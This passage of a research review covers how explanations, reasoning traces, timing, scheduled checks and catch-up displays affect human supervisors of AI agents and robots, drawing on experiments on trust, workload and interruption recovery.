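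Participants then ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could and completed NASA's workload questionnaire. The ranking score measured how much a person's comparisons between features overlapped with the true ones. The path score compared a person's path with the best and worst possible paths. For example, if the best path earned 5 points, the worst earned −3 and the person's path earned 3, the score would be 1 − (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − (−3)) = 0.75.

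The correlations were:

| Rewards being explained | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, rewards falling with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, gradual change in value | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, value changing in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

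In all four cases, distortion predicted how well people could rank the features. The link between complexity and workload was weaker and was significant in only one case. It was significant in both experiments when Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two sets of rewards and adjusted for people who habitually gave high or low ratings. The results therefore support the theory's account of understanding more strongly than its account of workload.

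In the grid experiment, the heat map lay on the grid where people drew their paths. In the colour experiment, they had to read a map of colours and then apply it to a different grid. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step may help explain why the path scores failed there, along with lucky guesses by people whose maps gave them no information. The bottleneck objective measures how many bits an explanation contains, but not where they appear on the screen.

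The method also requires the true reward function, which a designer can write down for a small grid but usually not for an agent that shops or edits documents. The distinction between complexity and distortion is still useful without the mathematics. In the aquarium run, the family would have learned much more about the answer from a simple note, "the youth price is a guess", than from a long, complex account of the pages visited.

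### Why extra detail only sometimes raises effort

The review appears to conflict with the Dota 2 experiment, in which viewers who could read reasons reported more effort than those with no prompts. Part of the conflict arises because the reviewed experiments generally compared fuller displays with plainer ones. That is closer to comparing reasons with status prompts, and the Dota 2 experiment found no significant difference between those two either.

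Format probably matters as well. The Dota 2 reasons were paragraphs beside a match that nobody could pause, while many of the reviewed displays used symbols that a person could see while doing the task. In one pair of studies with a simulated squad robot, a time symbol showed what the robot was prioritizing, and a red box beside a clock warned of a likely delay. A supervisor who has been taught what the red box means can take it in much faster than a paragraph.

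One of the two reviewed studies that found higher workload supports this explanation. People supervising a robot through a maze reported higher workload on the NASA questionnaire when the robot gave them more information, mainly because they rated the physical demand higher. The experimenters thought participants might have counted the additional reading as physical effort. In the other study, people's gaze rested longer on a squad robot's display when it showed more symbols. Another study that measured this found no significant change.

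When supervisors have a second task, the effort of reading a more detailed display can be hard to detect. Someone supervising a vehicle while watching for threats can read more about the vehicle by watching less for threats, without changing their total effort. An overall effort rating would not show this shift, which may have happened in the third nuclear experiment, so experimenters also need to measure how well people do the second task.

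Sanneman and colleagues gave their participants no time limit and no competing task, and complexity still had some relation to workload. Detail can therefore take effort to absorb even without time pressure, though time pressure leaves the supervisor less opportunity to absorb it. For this reason, Verhagen and colleagues had their adaptive robot take time pressure into account.

Expertise could make detail more or less useful, because experts can process a detailed message faster but may already know what it contains. Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested less and more detailed explanations in a simulated rescue with 42 participants. Zhou sorted the participants into three levels of gaming expertise, based on how often they played and their scores in a practice task.

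Zhou found no evidence that matching the amount of detail to expertise improved people's experience. People who reported higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations, whatever their expertise. With an average of 14 people at each level, the study could have missed a useful effect. Skill at games is also a poor substitute for knowledge of the agent's field.

### Reasoning traces from language models

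The displays in most of these experiments showed a few symbols or sentences. An agent built on a language model can produce pages of reasoning trace, the step-by-step text the model writes before it answers. The trace is only one part of the full record of a run, and often the longest.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants read passages with a model's answer and its reasoning. They rated the verbose traces of R1, a DeepSeek model, as the hardest to interpret and the most mentally demanding, and found summaries easier to follow.

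Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had to find errors in a model's reasoning, which they described as too long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of the argument when the model corrected itself or jumped to a new point. To find faults, some checked the initial plan, some checked the key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Many wanted a shorter format that highlighted assumptions and turning points.

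#### Effects on performance and self-assessment

Complaints about length do not prove that long traces lead to worse decisions. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested this with 559 people who solved ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. A chat with an AI model appeared beside each problem. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

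In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people who saw summaries of the model's reasoning scored about as well as those who saw only answers, but they trusted the model more and found the interaction more appealing. People who saw full traces scored worse than those who saw only answers. All three groups substantially overestimated their performance, and the group with full traces overestimated it most. The researchers had predicted that reasoning in either form would improve scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their own performance, but neither prediction held.

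The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. It suggests that a summary can make people feel better about an AI's help without making them better at judging it, so supervisors who read summaries may rely on the AI too much.

The result for full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 offers only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues gave the third group a different model, gpt-oss-20b, which shows all of it. They chose problems on which both models averaged five correct answers out of ten. This controls for the quality of the answers but not for the clarity of the reasoning. Participants in the third group also saw the answer only if they pressed a button. Because the length of the trace, the model and the button all changed together, the study doesn't isolate verbosity, although Fernandes and colleagues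 write that it does.

They also examined how the traces might lead to overconfidence. Their analysis pointed to how appealing people found the interaction, not how much they trusted the model. They suggest that smoothly written text gives readers a feeling of understanding, which readers then mistake for their own ability. The analysis is consistent with this explanation, but they did not vary appeal independently, so the study cannot show that appeal caused the overconfidence.

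Fernandes and colleagues recommend that interfaces ask people for their own reasoning before showing the model's. They intended the button to encourage some independent thinking, but the group that had it did worst. Participants reached the button only after reading the model's reasoning, so the experiment did not test the recommended order.

#### Showing decisions instead of the whole trace

Another approach is to pick out the points in a trace that a person might want to change. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch its errors, but mostly found its traces illegible. One person without a technical background could not evaluate what the agent was doing and largely trusted it.

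Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It reads the run as it happens, lists decisions the agent has made without being told, and suggests what to do next. Sixteen people used an agent to build a web application or generate a video, with and without Sidecar. They spent 13% of their waiting time on unrelated activities with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. With Sidecar, they also noticed decisions that their instructions had left open and that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work.

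Participants reported a higher workload with Sidecar. Some of the effort went into thinking about the task, which they welcomed, and the rest went into interpreting Sidecar's suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing. They had the most trouble with suggestions that arrived too often or were several steps ahead of the agent. The sessions were short and participants were still learning the interface, which may have added to the effort. Because Sidecar combined a chat, a list of decisions and suggestions for later steps, the study does not show which of these kept people's attention on the task.

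## Explaining before, during or after the action

Some of the live suggestions that gave Sidecar's users trouble might have been welcome before the run began or a few minutes later. Lyons writes in *Being Transparent about Transparency* that a robotic system may need to give people information before, during or after they interact with it. Most experiments on transparency only cover the time while the agent is acting, which is often when the supervisor has the least attention to spare.

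### Moving explanations to quieter times

Displaced transparency, an idea dating from 2018, means moving much of this information into planning beforehand and debriefing afterwards. This spares a busy supervisor some reading, and it still works when the agent cannot report, for example because an enemy is jamming its radio. Human teams already talk through goals and contingencies in advance and go over their decisions later, and well-integrated teams often communicate less during the work than poorly integrated ones.

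The original illustration is a reconnaissance mission. A supervisor and an agent agree that the agent will spend the first hour travelling to a search area and the second hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it will monitor the target for an hour. If not, it will leave for an exit point. With this plan in mind, the supervisor can infer a good deal from very short messages (their wording and the last three times are invented):

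| Time into the mission | Agent's message | What the supervisor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | None | The agent is on its way to the search area and will start searching at 1:00 |
| 1:30 | "Target found" | It will stay to monitor the target after 2:00 |
| 2:10 | "Monitoring" | It found a target during the search |
| 2:30 | "Fuel leak" | It will have to give up monitoring, and it is roughly a known distance from home |

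At 45 minutes, the supervisor knows what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, without having received a message. The agent needs to report only departures from the plan. The supervisor can also ask shorter questions. If a supervisor who missed the sighting asks "Why are you monitoring?", the agent can tell which fact is missing, because the plan allows only one reason for monitoring.

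These inferences are only as reliable as the plan. Silence at 45 minutes could mean that all is well, that the radio has failed, or that the agent has gone off course without detecting it. The agent also has to recognise when a step departs from the plan. If the aquarium plan had told the agent to stop and ask whenever it could not find a price, the supervisor would have known what came next from the message "Youth price not found" alone. Without such a rule, the agent can treat an estimate as an ordinary step and not report it.

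### Explanation as model reconciliation

Model reconciliation, a theory from automated planning, gives a reason to expect these benefits. The supervisor and the agent each have a model of the task that covers the possible actions and each action's requirements and cost. If both models lead to the same expectations, neither party needs an explanation. When the agent does something the supervisor's model does not predict, an explanation resolves the mismatch between the models.

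Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a mathematical version of this theory. The size of the mismatch is

cost(π, M) − cost*(M)

Here π is the robot's plan and M is the person's model. The first term is the cost of the robot's plan under M, and the second is the lowest cost of any plan under M. An explanation is a set of facts from the robot's own model that reduces the difference between the two terms. It is complete when the difference reaches zero, and a minimal complete explanation does this with the fewest facts.

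Suppose a rover has to photograph a rock. Driving there takes 2 units, calibrating the camera takes 1 and photographing the rock takes 1. The rover plans to do all three, for a total of 4. A person who does not know about calibration expects it only to drive and photograph the rock, for a total of 3, so the mismatch is 1. Once the person learns that the camera needs calibrating first, the lowest total they can find for a plan is also 4, and the mismatch disappears. The rover's storage may also be limited, but that does not affect this plan, so a minimal explanation leaves it out.

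Generating such an explanation requires knowing what the person believes. In their experiment, Zakershahrak and colleagues knew which facts participants lacked because they had withheld them, but a designer can only guess what a real supervisor does not know.

The definition also brings the person's model closer to the robot's, never the reverse. That is harmless when the robot's model is correct, as it was in the tests. But the aquarium agent had wrongly assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and an explanation that only led the family to accept this assumption would have spread the mistake. Supervisors also need to be able to correct the agent's model, and a planning discussion gives them a chance to do so.

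The 2018 proposal for displaced transparency drew four predictions from the theory:

- People and agents whose models match will need less time, effort and communication to reach a given level of situation awareness.
- Moving explanations to before or after the action will improve situation awareness and reduce workload, even when the supervisor is busy or communication is restricted.
- Reconciling models beforehand will help team members infer what the others will do, even in situations that nobody planned for.
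- Debriefing will improve such predictions on later missions.

No experiment had tested these predictions when the proposal appeared. The proposal outlined an experiment in which a robot fetches a medical kit from one of several rooms, while the experimenter varies what the person knows about where the kits are and how the robot chooses. Existing support for the fourth prediction came mainly from debriefs of human teams. Zakershahrak and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the second prediction, and its result suggests the opposite.

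### Spreading an explanation through the run

Zakershahrak and colleagues argue that a complex explanation can overload a person even when it comes before the task starts. In their example, a voice assistant helps Mark get ready for work. He has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime, his car has broken down and he has run out of coffee beans. The assistant could tell him everything when he wakes up, but they would rather it mentioned the beans when he is about to make coffee, the meeting when he is about to cook breakfast and the car when he needs to call a taxi.

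The software compares the robot's plan with the plan the person would expect and finds the first action where the two differ. Just before that action, the robot gives the person the facts needed to make sense of it. The software then updates its model of what the person knows and looks for the next difference. One version ensures that the whole plan so far still makes sense, because a new fact can make an earlier action look wrong again. Another considers only the next action. A third allows for several equally good plans and requires only that one of them start the same way as the robot's.

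In ten simulated planning problems, each part of a divided explanation contained between 1 and 1.7 facts on average, compared with 3 to 6 facts for the minimal complete explanation given all at once. Checking the whole plan so far made the exact search slow, and the faster approximation has to work out every part of the explanation before the robot starts. The approximation therefore suits a robot whose plan is fixed, but not an agent that discovers halfway through a run that a price is missing, because the agent could not have scheduled an explanation of that in advance.

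#### The rover experiment

Zakershahrak and colleagues tested the approach with 150 people recruited online, 30 for each of five ways of delivering an explanation. Each person supervised a simulated rover that collected samples and took pictures on Mars. The introduction did not mention the rover's limited storage and memory or its need to calibrate its camera. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable, and also had three spatial puzzles to solve. The researchers had inserted two random actions among the 30.

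| Delivery of the explanation | Facts given | Actions judged questionable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parts at even intervals | 5 | 8.8 | 75% |
| All at once | 5 | 7.3 | 80% |
| Timed to make sense of the whole plan so far | 6 | 5.3 | 86% |
| Timed to make sense of the next action | 5 | 5.3 | 85% |
| Timed to match any equally cheap plan | 3 | 4.9 | 87% |

The three groups with timed explanations were significantly more accurate than the other two and reported lower workload. Receiving fewer facts at a time cannot fully explain these results, because people who received one fact at a time at random did worse than those who received everything together. The facts seem to have helped when they came just before the action they explained. Someone who sees the rover calibrate its camera before learning that it had to may already have marked the action as questionable.

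The accuracy figures show only how often each group questioned actions that were fine, because Zakershahrak and colleagues discarded the responses of everyone who failed to identify the two random actions. That left 94 of the 150 participants, all of whom had caught both errors.

Discarded responses made up 22 of the 60 responses (37%) in the two groups without timed explanations and 34 of the 90 (38%) in the other three. Timed explanations apparently reduced false alarms without helping people catch more errors. Fewer false alarms would save supervisors time, but those worried about missed errors would gain little.

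In this experiment, facts given in advance produced a higher workload than facts given during the run, contrary to the second prediction. But the participants were new to the task and received the advance explanation as a list of facts, with no chance to discuss it. A supervisor who had planned several missions with the same rover would already know about the camera and would need neither kind of explanation. Planning is probably better suited to goals, priorities and rules for likely problems, which apply throughout a run. A fact that matters to only one action is easier to use just before that action.

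### Comparing explanations before and after an action

Experiments on automated driving have compared the timing of explanations more directly. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator where the car did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events on each. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it spoke seven seconds before acting, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained itself within a second after acting. On the fourth, it explained and then, seven seconds later, asked for permission to act.

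People rated the car most trustworthy when it explained its actions beforehand, significantly more so than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.013), explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked for permission (p = 0.04). When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for explanations before and after, they found no significant advantage over no explanation, so providing an explanation was not enough by itself to increase trust.

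Participants also liked the car better when it explained itself beforehand than when it was silent or asked permission. Du and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that people prefer explanations before an action to explanations after it, but they report no significant difference in preference between the two. They also found no significant differences in workload or anxiety.

Asking permission gave people more control, but they thought the car was less intelligent when it asked than when it explained its action and went ahead. However, when they ranked the four drives by trust, these two did not differ significantly. Du and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the request as a sign that the car could not decide for itself.

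The study shows less about timing than its design suggests, because the events differed between drives. In one drive, the car explained before acting that it was slowing for an oversized vehicle. In the second, it explained after acting that it had changed lanes because of an obstruction, a stopped truck. People may have trusted the car less on the second drive partly because of what it did. Workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so even a well-timed explanation could not have reduced it much. The participants had no driving to do, so their experience may differ from that of a supervisor with several other jobs.

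Earlier driving studies fit the same pattern. According to Du and colleagues, three studies in which the car explained its actions beforehand found benefits such as greater trust or acceptance. In a fourth, the car asked the driver to take over and explained the reason afterwards. Trust did not rise significantly, but drivers felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers.

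#### Explaining something unwelcome

The advantage of advance notice disappeared when a robot did something people did not want. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (Stange and Kopp, 2021), a social robot explained an undesirable behaviour either before or after carrying it out. People who heard the explanation first judged the behaviour less desirable, although Stange and Kopp had expected the earlier explanation to help. In exploratory analyses, these people were also less uncertain about what would happen next, but they felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it.

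The results of the two experiments may differ because Du and colleagues' car always did something reasonable. Advance notice prepares people for a sensible action, but it also gives them time to object to an unwelcome one, and they may feel helpless if they cannot prevent it. Stange (2022), in *Tell Me Why (and What)! Self-Explanations for Autonomous Social Robot Behavior*, concludes that the right time for an explanation depends on the social situation, and that its effect also depends on its content and on whether people want the behaviour.

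The loss of trust that Stange and Kopp found may be useful to a supervisor if the agent is about to do something wrong and the supervisor can stop it. The published measures cover how people saw the robot and its behaviour, so they don't show whether earlier explanations would have led to better interventions.

#### Explaining a failure before it happens

A robot that can predict its own failures can give a more useful explanation before it acts. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) had 186 people watch videos of a robot assembling gearbox kits. The robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy, a tray for the parts, but the experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it or put the caddy out of reach.

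In the most basic version, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. A second version waited for an action to fail, then named the action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The third continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan. When one no longer held, the robot stated the problem and the part of the task it would be unable to do. People rated the third version as more intelligent and trustworthy than the second, and its explanations as more understandable and better timed.

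The earlier explanation was also more specific. "Not able to detect screw" could mean that the bin was empty or that something was blocking the camera, and each problem needs a different remedy. The third version could identify the problem because the checks that predicted the failure also revealed its cause. The experiment therefore cannot separate the value of hearing early from the value of hearing the cause. Participants also did not have to repair anything, so their ratings do not show whether they would have helped the robot sooner or more effectively.

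The checks may be the most useful part of the design for other agents. An agent that must find four current prices could test for all four before calculating a total, and report any missing price while the supervisor can still look it up. LeMasurier and colleagues inserted their checks by hand, which is practical for a robot with a short, known task but harder for an agent that works on unfamiliar websites.

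### How much warning a supervisor needs

An explanation given before an action helps a supervisor intervene only if they have time to understand it and respond. In *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Bairy (2025) developed an algorithm that uses a model of attention to time a car's explanations. The model predicts attention from how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look at, how likely it is to offer new information and how valuable that information is. Bairy and colleagues had earlier used this model to predict that people would need a window of about three seconds.

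In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested the prediction with 17 people playing a game. Participants first responded to colour words, to measure how quickly they processed a minimal instruction. They then collected coins of the colour named in a brief cue, while ignoring distractions. They took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on a cue.

The agreement with the prediction is encouraging, but designers can learn little from it about how early to give a reason. A colour cue is an order that requires almost no interpretation, but a supervisor who learns why an agent wants to make a payment has to decide whether the reason is good and whether to stop the payment. Slow responses are also hard to see in an average, and a safe warning has to come early enough for the slowest people. With 17 participants, Bairy and colleagues had little data on them.

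Bairy and colleagues also found that people who reported more mental demand tended to report more effort and frustration. They present this as evidence of how timing affects workload, but a correlation among three ratings does not show what caused any of them.

Even so, 2.58 seconds is a useful minimum response time. If a car gives seven seconds' notice, as in Du and colleagues' study, a person who needs 2.58 seconds to respond has 4.42 seconds left to read the reason. At an average reading speed, that is enough for about 17 words, with no time to think about them. A supervisor who has to look back from another task will need longer. If the reason were as long as those in the Dota 2 experiment, the supervisor would still be reading it when the car acted.

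### What a late explanation can still change

An after-action explanation comes too late to stop the action, but it can change what happens next time, so its value depends partly on how often the task recurs. If an agent makes the same £10 mistake in a weekly order, an explanation after the first order could save £510 over the next 51 weeks. For a task the supervisor will never repeat, an explanation may still help them repair the damage.

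Explaining after the action also has advantages. An explanation given in advance can describe only what the agent plans to do, and the agent may do something else if, for example, a page fails to load. After the action, the supervisor can compare the explanation with the result and take as long as they need. But by the time they find a mistake, later steps may already have built on it.

These considerations suggest sorting an agent's decisions by how easily someone can undo them and whether the supervisor could respond in time. The table is a rule of thumb rather than an experimental finding:

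| | The supervisor could act in time | The supervisor could not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to undo** | Explain beforehand and let the supervisor refuse, as when an agent is about to buy annual passes | Agree limits during planning and explain afterwards, as when a car swerves to avoid a collision |
| **Easy to undo** | Give a short status prompt and keep the reason available, as when an agent uses an estimate in a draft | Explain afterwards and offer a way to undo it, as when an agent renames hundreds of files at once |

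Timed explanations during the run are most useful in the left-hand column, though designers also have to decide when an interruption is worthwhile.

A decision can move from one row to another as the run continues. While the estimated youth price is only a number in a draft, it is easy to replace, so the explanation can wait. The family needs the explanation before they pay for the passes.

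## Interrupting supervisors and bringing them up to date

A warning that the agent is about to buy annual passes is useful only if someone in the family reads it. If they have gone to cook dinner, the agent has to interrupt them, which takes time from what they are doing. But if it never interrupts them, it may spend the whole run building on an early mistake.

### Scheduling checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat checking an agent's work as a scheduling problem. They ask after which steps the agent should pause for a check so that the person gets a correct result in the least time.

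The researchers began by watching eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. For most tasks, people checked only when the agent had finished, and seven of the eight disliked this. One of the agents let people take control at any time, but six said they still did not know when to look.

When a result was wrong, people usually went through four stages:

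1. **Confirm:** they compared the final screen with what they expected.
2. **Diagnose:** they went back to the beginning and inspected each step until they found the first wrong one.
3. **Correct:** they told the agent what to do instead.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

The model needs the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time that each stage takes. If all steps are alike, the expected time from one check to the end of the task is

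c + p^(j−i) V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) (1 − p) [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs from m = i + 1 to m = j. The terms are:

- **i** and **j**: the last step the supervisor has confirmed, and the step after which the next check comes.
- **p**: the chance that the agent gets a step right.
- **m**: the first wrong step.
- **c, d, f** and **r**: the time needed to confirm, to inspect one step, to correct an error and to redo one step.
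- **V(x)**: the lowest expected time still to come once the supervisor has confirmed everything up to step x.

The calculation always includes the supervisor's check, c. If every step was right, the supervisor continues from step j. If the first error was at step m, they inspect the steps up to m, correct the error and wait for the agent to redo steps m to j. The calculation then resumes from the step before the error, because the agent may get the same step wrong again.

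The software finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the run, where a check is required. For each step that the supervisor might have confirmed last, it tries every possible next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. It can ignore the time spent on corrections, since the supervisor has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

#### An example with ten steps

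Suppose a run has ten steps of one minute each, with a 5% chance of error at each step. The chance of a clean run is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and inspecting a step takes 10 seconds. The model's rule then puts checks after steps 3, 6 and 10.

If the agent goes wrong at step 5, the supervisor finds out after step 6. They inspect steps 4 and 5, which takes 20 seconds, and wait two minutes for the agent to redo steps 5 and 6. With a single check at the end, they would inspect five steps and wait six minutes.

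The table gives the average time in seconds beyond the first ten minutes of work, leaving out corrections:

| Checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 210.5 | 5.3 | 31.6 | 247.4 |
| Only at the end | 30.5 | 25.0 | 173.7 | 229.2 |
| After steps 3, 6 and 10 | 70.5 | 11.1 | 69.5 | 151.1 |

The redoing figures are easy to verify. Each step produces an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053 errors, counting repeated failures. With one check at the end, an error at step 1 means redoing ten steps, an error at step 2 means redoing nine, and so on. The expected redoing is therefore 0.053 × (10 + 9 + … + 1), or about 2.9 minutes. The figures assume the checks stay where they are after an error. The full model reschedules them each time, which saves only about one second more.

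The three checks save time only if the wait for redone work counts as the supervisor's time, as Zhou and colleagues count it. A supervisor who can do something else during that wait loses only the time spent confirming and diagnosing, which is about 56 seconds with one check at the end and 82 seconds with three checks. Being called away from another job may also make each check take longer. If a check takes 60 seconds instead of 20, three checks (292 seconds in total) are no better than one at the end (290 seconds), and two checks, after steps 5 and 10, take less time than either, at 261 seconds. A schedule that suits a supervisor who is watching the agent may therefore interrupt too often for one who has left to do other work.

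#### The test with people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played the cooking game Overcooked. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the model's scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Average completion time fell 13.5% with the scheduled checks, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the extra checks.

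The time saved depended on where the error was. The model's schedule cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had only the latest steps to consider.

Every run in this comparison contained an error. With the accuracy figures that Zhou and colleagues gave the model, about a third of runs should have no errors, and an extra check only adds time to those runs. The average time saved in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller.

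Participants did not try other schedules, such as a check after every step. In simulations, the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best of the random schedules with the same number of checks. When steps are equally reliable, a sensible number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement. Placement matters more when some steps are riskier. In a simulated 16-step task with four error-prone steps in a row, the model concentrated its checks there.

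More reliable agents need fewer checks. For a 16-step task, the model's recommended schedule is to check after nearly every step if the agent is right 70% of the time or less, but only at the end if it is right 99% of the time. People's preferences did not always follow reliability. They expected few checks on a trivial job such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at it.

The model also assumes that a supervisor who checks will find any error. But in the preliminary study, people missed an error in five of 40 runs, and half of those who got an estimated youth price in the aquarium task never noticed that it was an estimate. The model leaves out how much harm an error could do. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Ranking messages by uncertainty and consequence, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang proposed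 for drones, serves a similar purpose.

### Messages triggered by events

An agent can also send a message when something happens instead of at scheduled points. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tried this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), with an agent that played Overcooked alongside a person. One part of the agent chose among twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carried them out. The first part chose again at every moment of the game, and people in pilot tests found a message about each choice overwhelming.

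Fernandes and Sardinha therefore had the agent send a message only when the person was in its way, when it chose an essential subtask, when it had travelled a set distance since its last message, or when it changed subtask. Messages had to be at least six seconds apart. Of the 38 participants, 14 received no messages, 14 received them as text and 10 heard them spoken. Each participant played four 80-second sessions.

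People without messages scored 125 on average, compared with 114 for the other two groups combined. Neither this difference (p = 0.136) nor the differences in workload were significant. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points in favour of no messages to about 4 points in favour of messages, which rules out a large benefit from messages in this game but not a small one.

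Scores rose fastest in the group that heard the messages, by 11.2 points a session, compared with 8.0 in the text group and 5.4 in the group with no messages. That difference was not significant either. Several people in the text group said they had not noticed the messages until later sessions, so some may have played much of the game as if they had none.

The experiment cannot show whether a change of subtask is a good trigger, because it was one of four triggers. But it did reveal a problem: the agent sometimes dropped a subtask partway through, which made its last message wrong. A web agent that announced every change of subtask could have the same problem if it often abandoned one page for another. The participants were also the agent's teammates, with food of their own to cook, and most were experienced gamers who could see what the agent was doing. A supervisor who cannot see the agent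 may find the messages more useful.

### Short waits

Many runs end before a supervisor can settle into another task. In Pu and colleagues' experiment with Sidecar, the chat that lists an agent's decisions as it works, the typical wait was a little over a minute. Without Sidecar, participants left the agent's tab during nearly half of these waits.

People in the earlier interviews said they could not tell how long a wait would last. One said that a task might take five seconds or an hour, and that they often missed the end of a run even when they were watching for it. People who left had two things to monitor, because the agent might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any time. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for fragmented attention was 6 without Sidecar and 3 with it, though using Sidecar took more mental effort.

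Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar to be easy to ignore. Their interviewees did not want pop-ups, so suggestions appear as small text below the chat and disappear when they are out of date. The researchers had hoped to match the number of suggestions to the length of the wait, but a language model could not predict that length well enough. Sidecar instead allows more suggestions the longer a wait has lasted, and holds back new ones while the person is typing to the agent.

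Participants opened 40% of the 112 suggestions and explicitly dismissed only 5. One person realised from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building in time to intervene. For waits of this length, a quiet list that people can glance at may be better than interrupting them, though it doesn't help a supervisor who has left the room.

### What a returning supervisor needs to know

Some research on interruptions involves tasks that don't change while the person is away, such as programming a video recorder. Someone returning to such a task has to remember what they were doing. An agent keeps working, so its supervisor also has to find out what happened in the meantime.

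A catch-up display therefore has to show what changed, what matters now and what awaits a decision. Here is an invented example for the aquarium run: "The agent is waiting for your approval to buy annual passes. The saving depends on an estimated youth price. While you were away, the agent found the other prices and assumed that you live outside Washington State." The decision comes first because the agent cannot continue without it, and the estimate comes next because it affects that decision. The display leaves out the pages the agent visited because the family does not need them to decide.

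An update that leaves out unfinished tasks can be dangerous. *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (Sasangohar, 2009) describes how an air traffic controller interrupted an airliner crew during their preflight checklist, the crew forgot to finish it, and the plane crashed after take-off with its flaps in the wrong position. The crew needed a reminder of the step they had not reached. A list of changes would not have helped, because the flaps had not changed.

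#### Replay or a list of changes

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared two ways of catching up after an interruption, a recording of the missed period and an automatic list of changes. Thirty-five people monitored a simulated airspace containing about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning towards their ship or suddenly losing altitude. In each of three 15-minute sessions, the screen went blank three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

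Each person used one of five displays. The reporting times do not include the time when the screen was blank:

| Display | What it provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | The current situation | 17 seconds to report a change that happened in view, 23 for one during an interruption |
| Replay | The period since the last interruption began, at 20 times normal speed | 22 and 32 seconds; people reported only half the changes made during interruptions |
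| Replay with markers | The same, with red triangles on aircraft as they changed | Fewer missed changes than with plain replay |
| Markers only | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few missed changes, but the most wrong reports |
| Change list | A table with the time, aircraft and nature of each change, linked to the map | 1 and 10 seconds; no missed changes and the fewest wrong reports |

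Replay did not help because people are poor at spotting changes, even when looking for them, and a fast replay requires them to spot several at once. Watching the replay also takes time. Participants with plain replay still used it more than 30 times a session, despite only five interruptions, and they used it as often in the last session as in the first. Frequent use of a catch-up tool is therefore weak evidence that it works.

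People rated their workload lower with the markers or the list than with the other displays. But the markers showed only which aircraft had changed, not how, so people often guessed. An unread badge beside an agent's name has much the same limitation, since it shows a supervisor that there is an update but not what happened.

Few real systems could match the change list, because its software detected every significant change using the same definition that the participants had to apply. Participants could almost copy their reports from the table. St. John and colleagues acknowledge that automatic detection raises problems of reliability and trust. A list that an agent compiles about itself could also leave out its guesses. Participants also only had to report changes, whereas someone supervising an agent has to decide what to do about them.

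#### Interrupted supervisors of unmanned aircraft

Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) included such decisions in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles). They suspected that replay had failed partly because viewers could not choose which events to see, so they put symbols for past events on a timeline. In one version, clicking a symbol showed the map at that moment. In another, people could also play back a chosen period at about ten times normal speed. A third group had neither, but everyone could read a log of messages.

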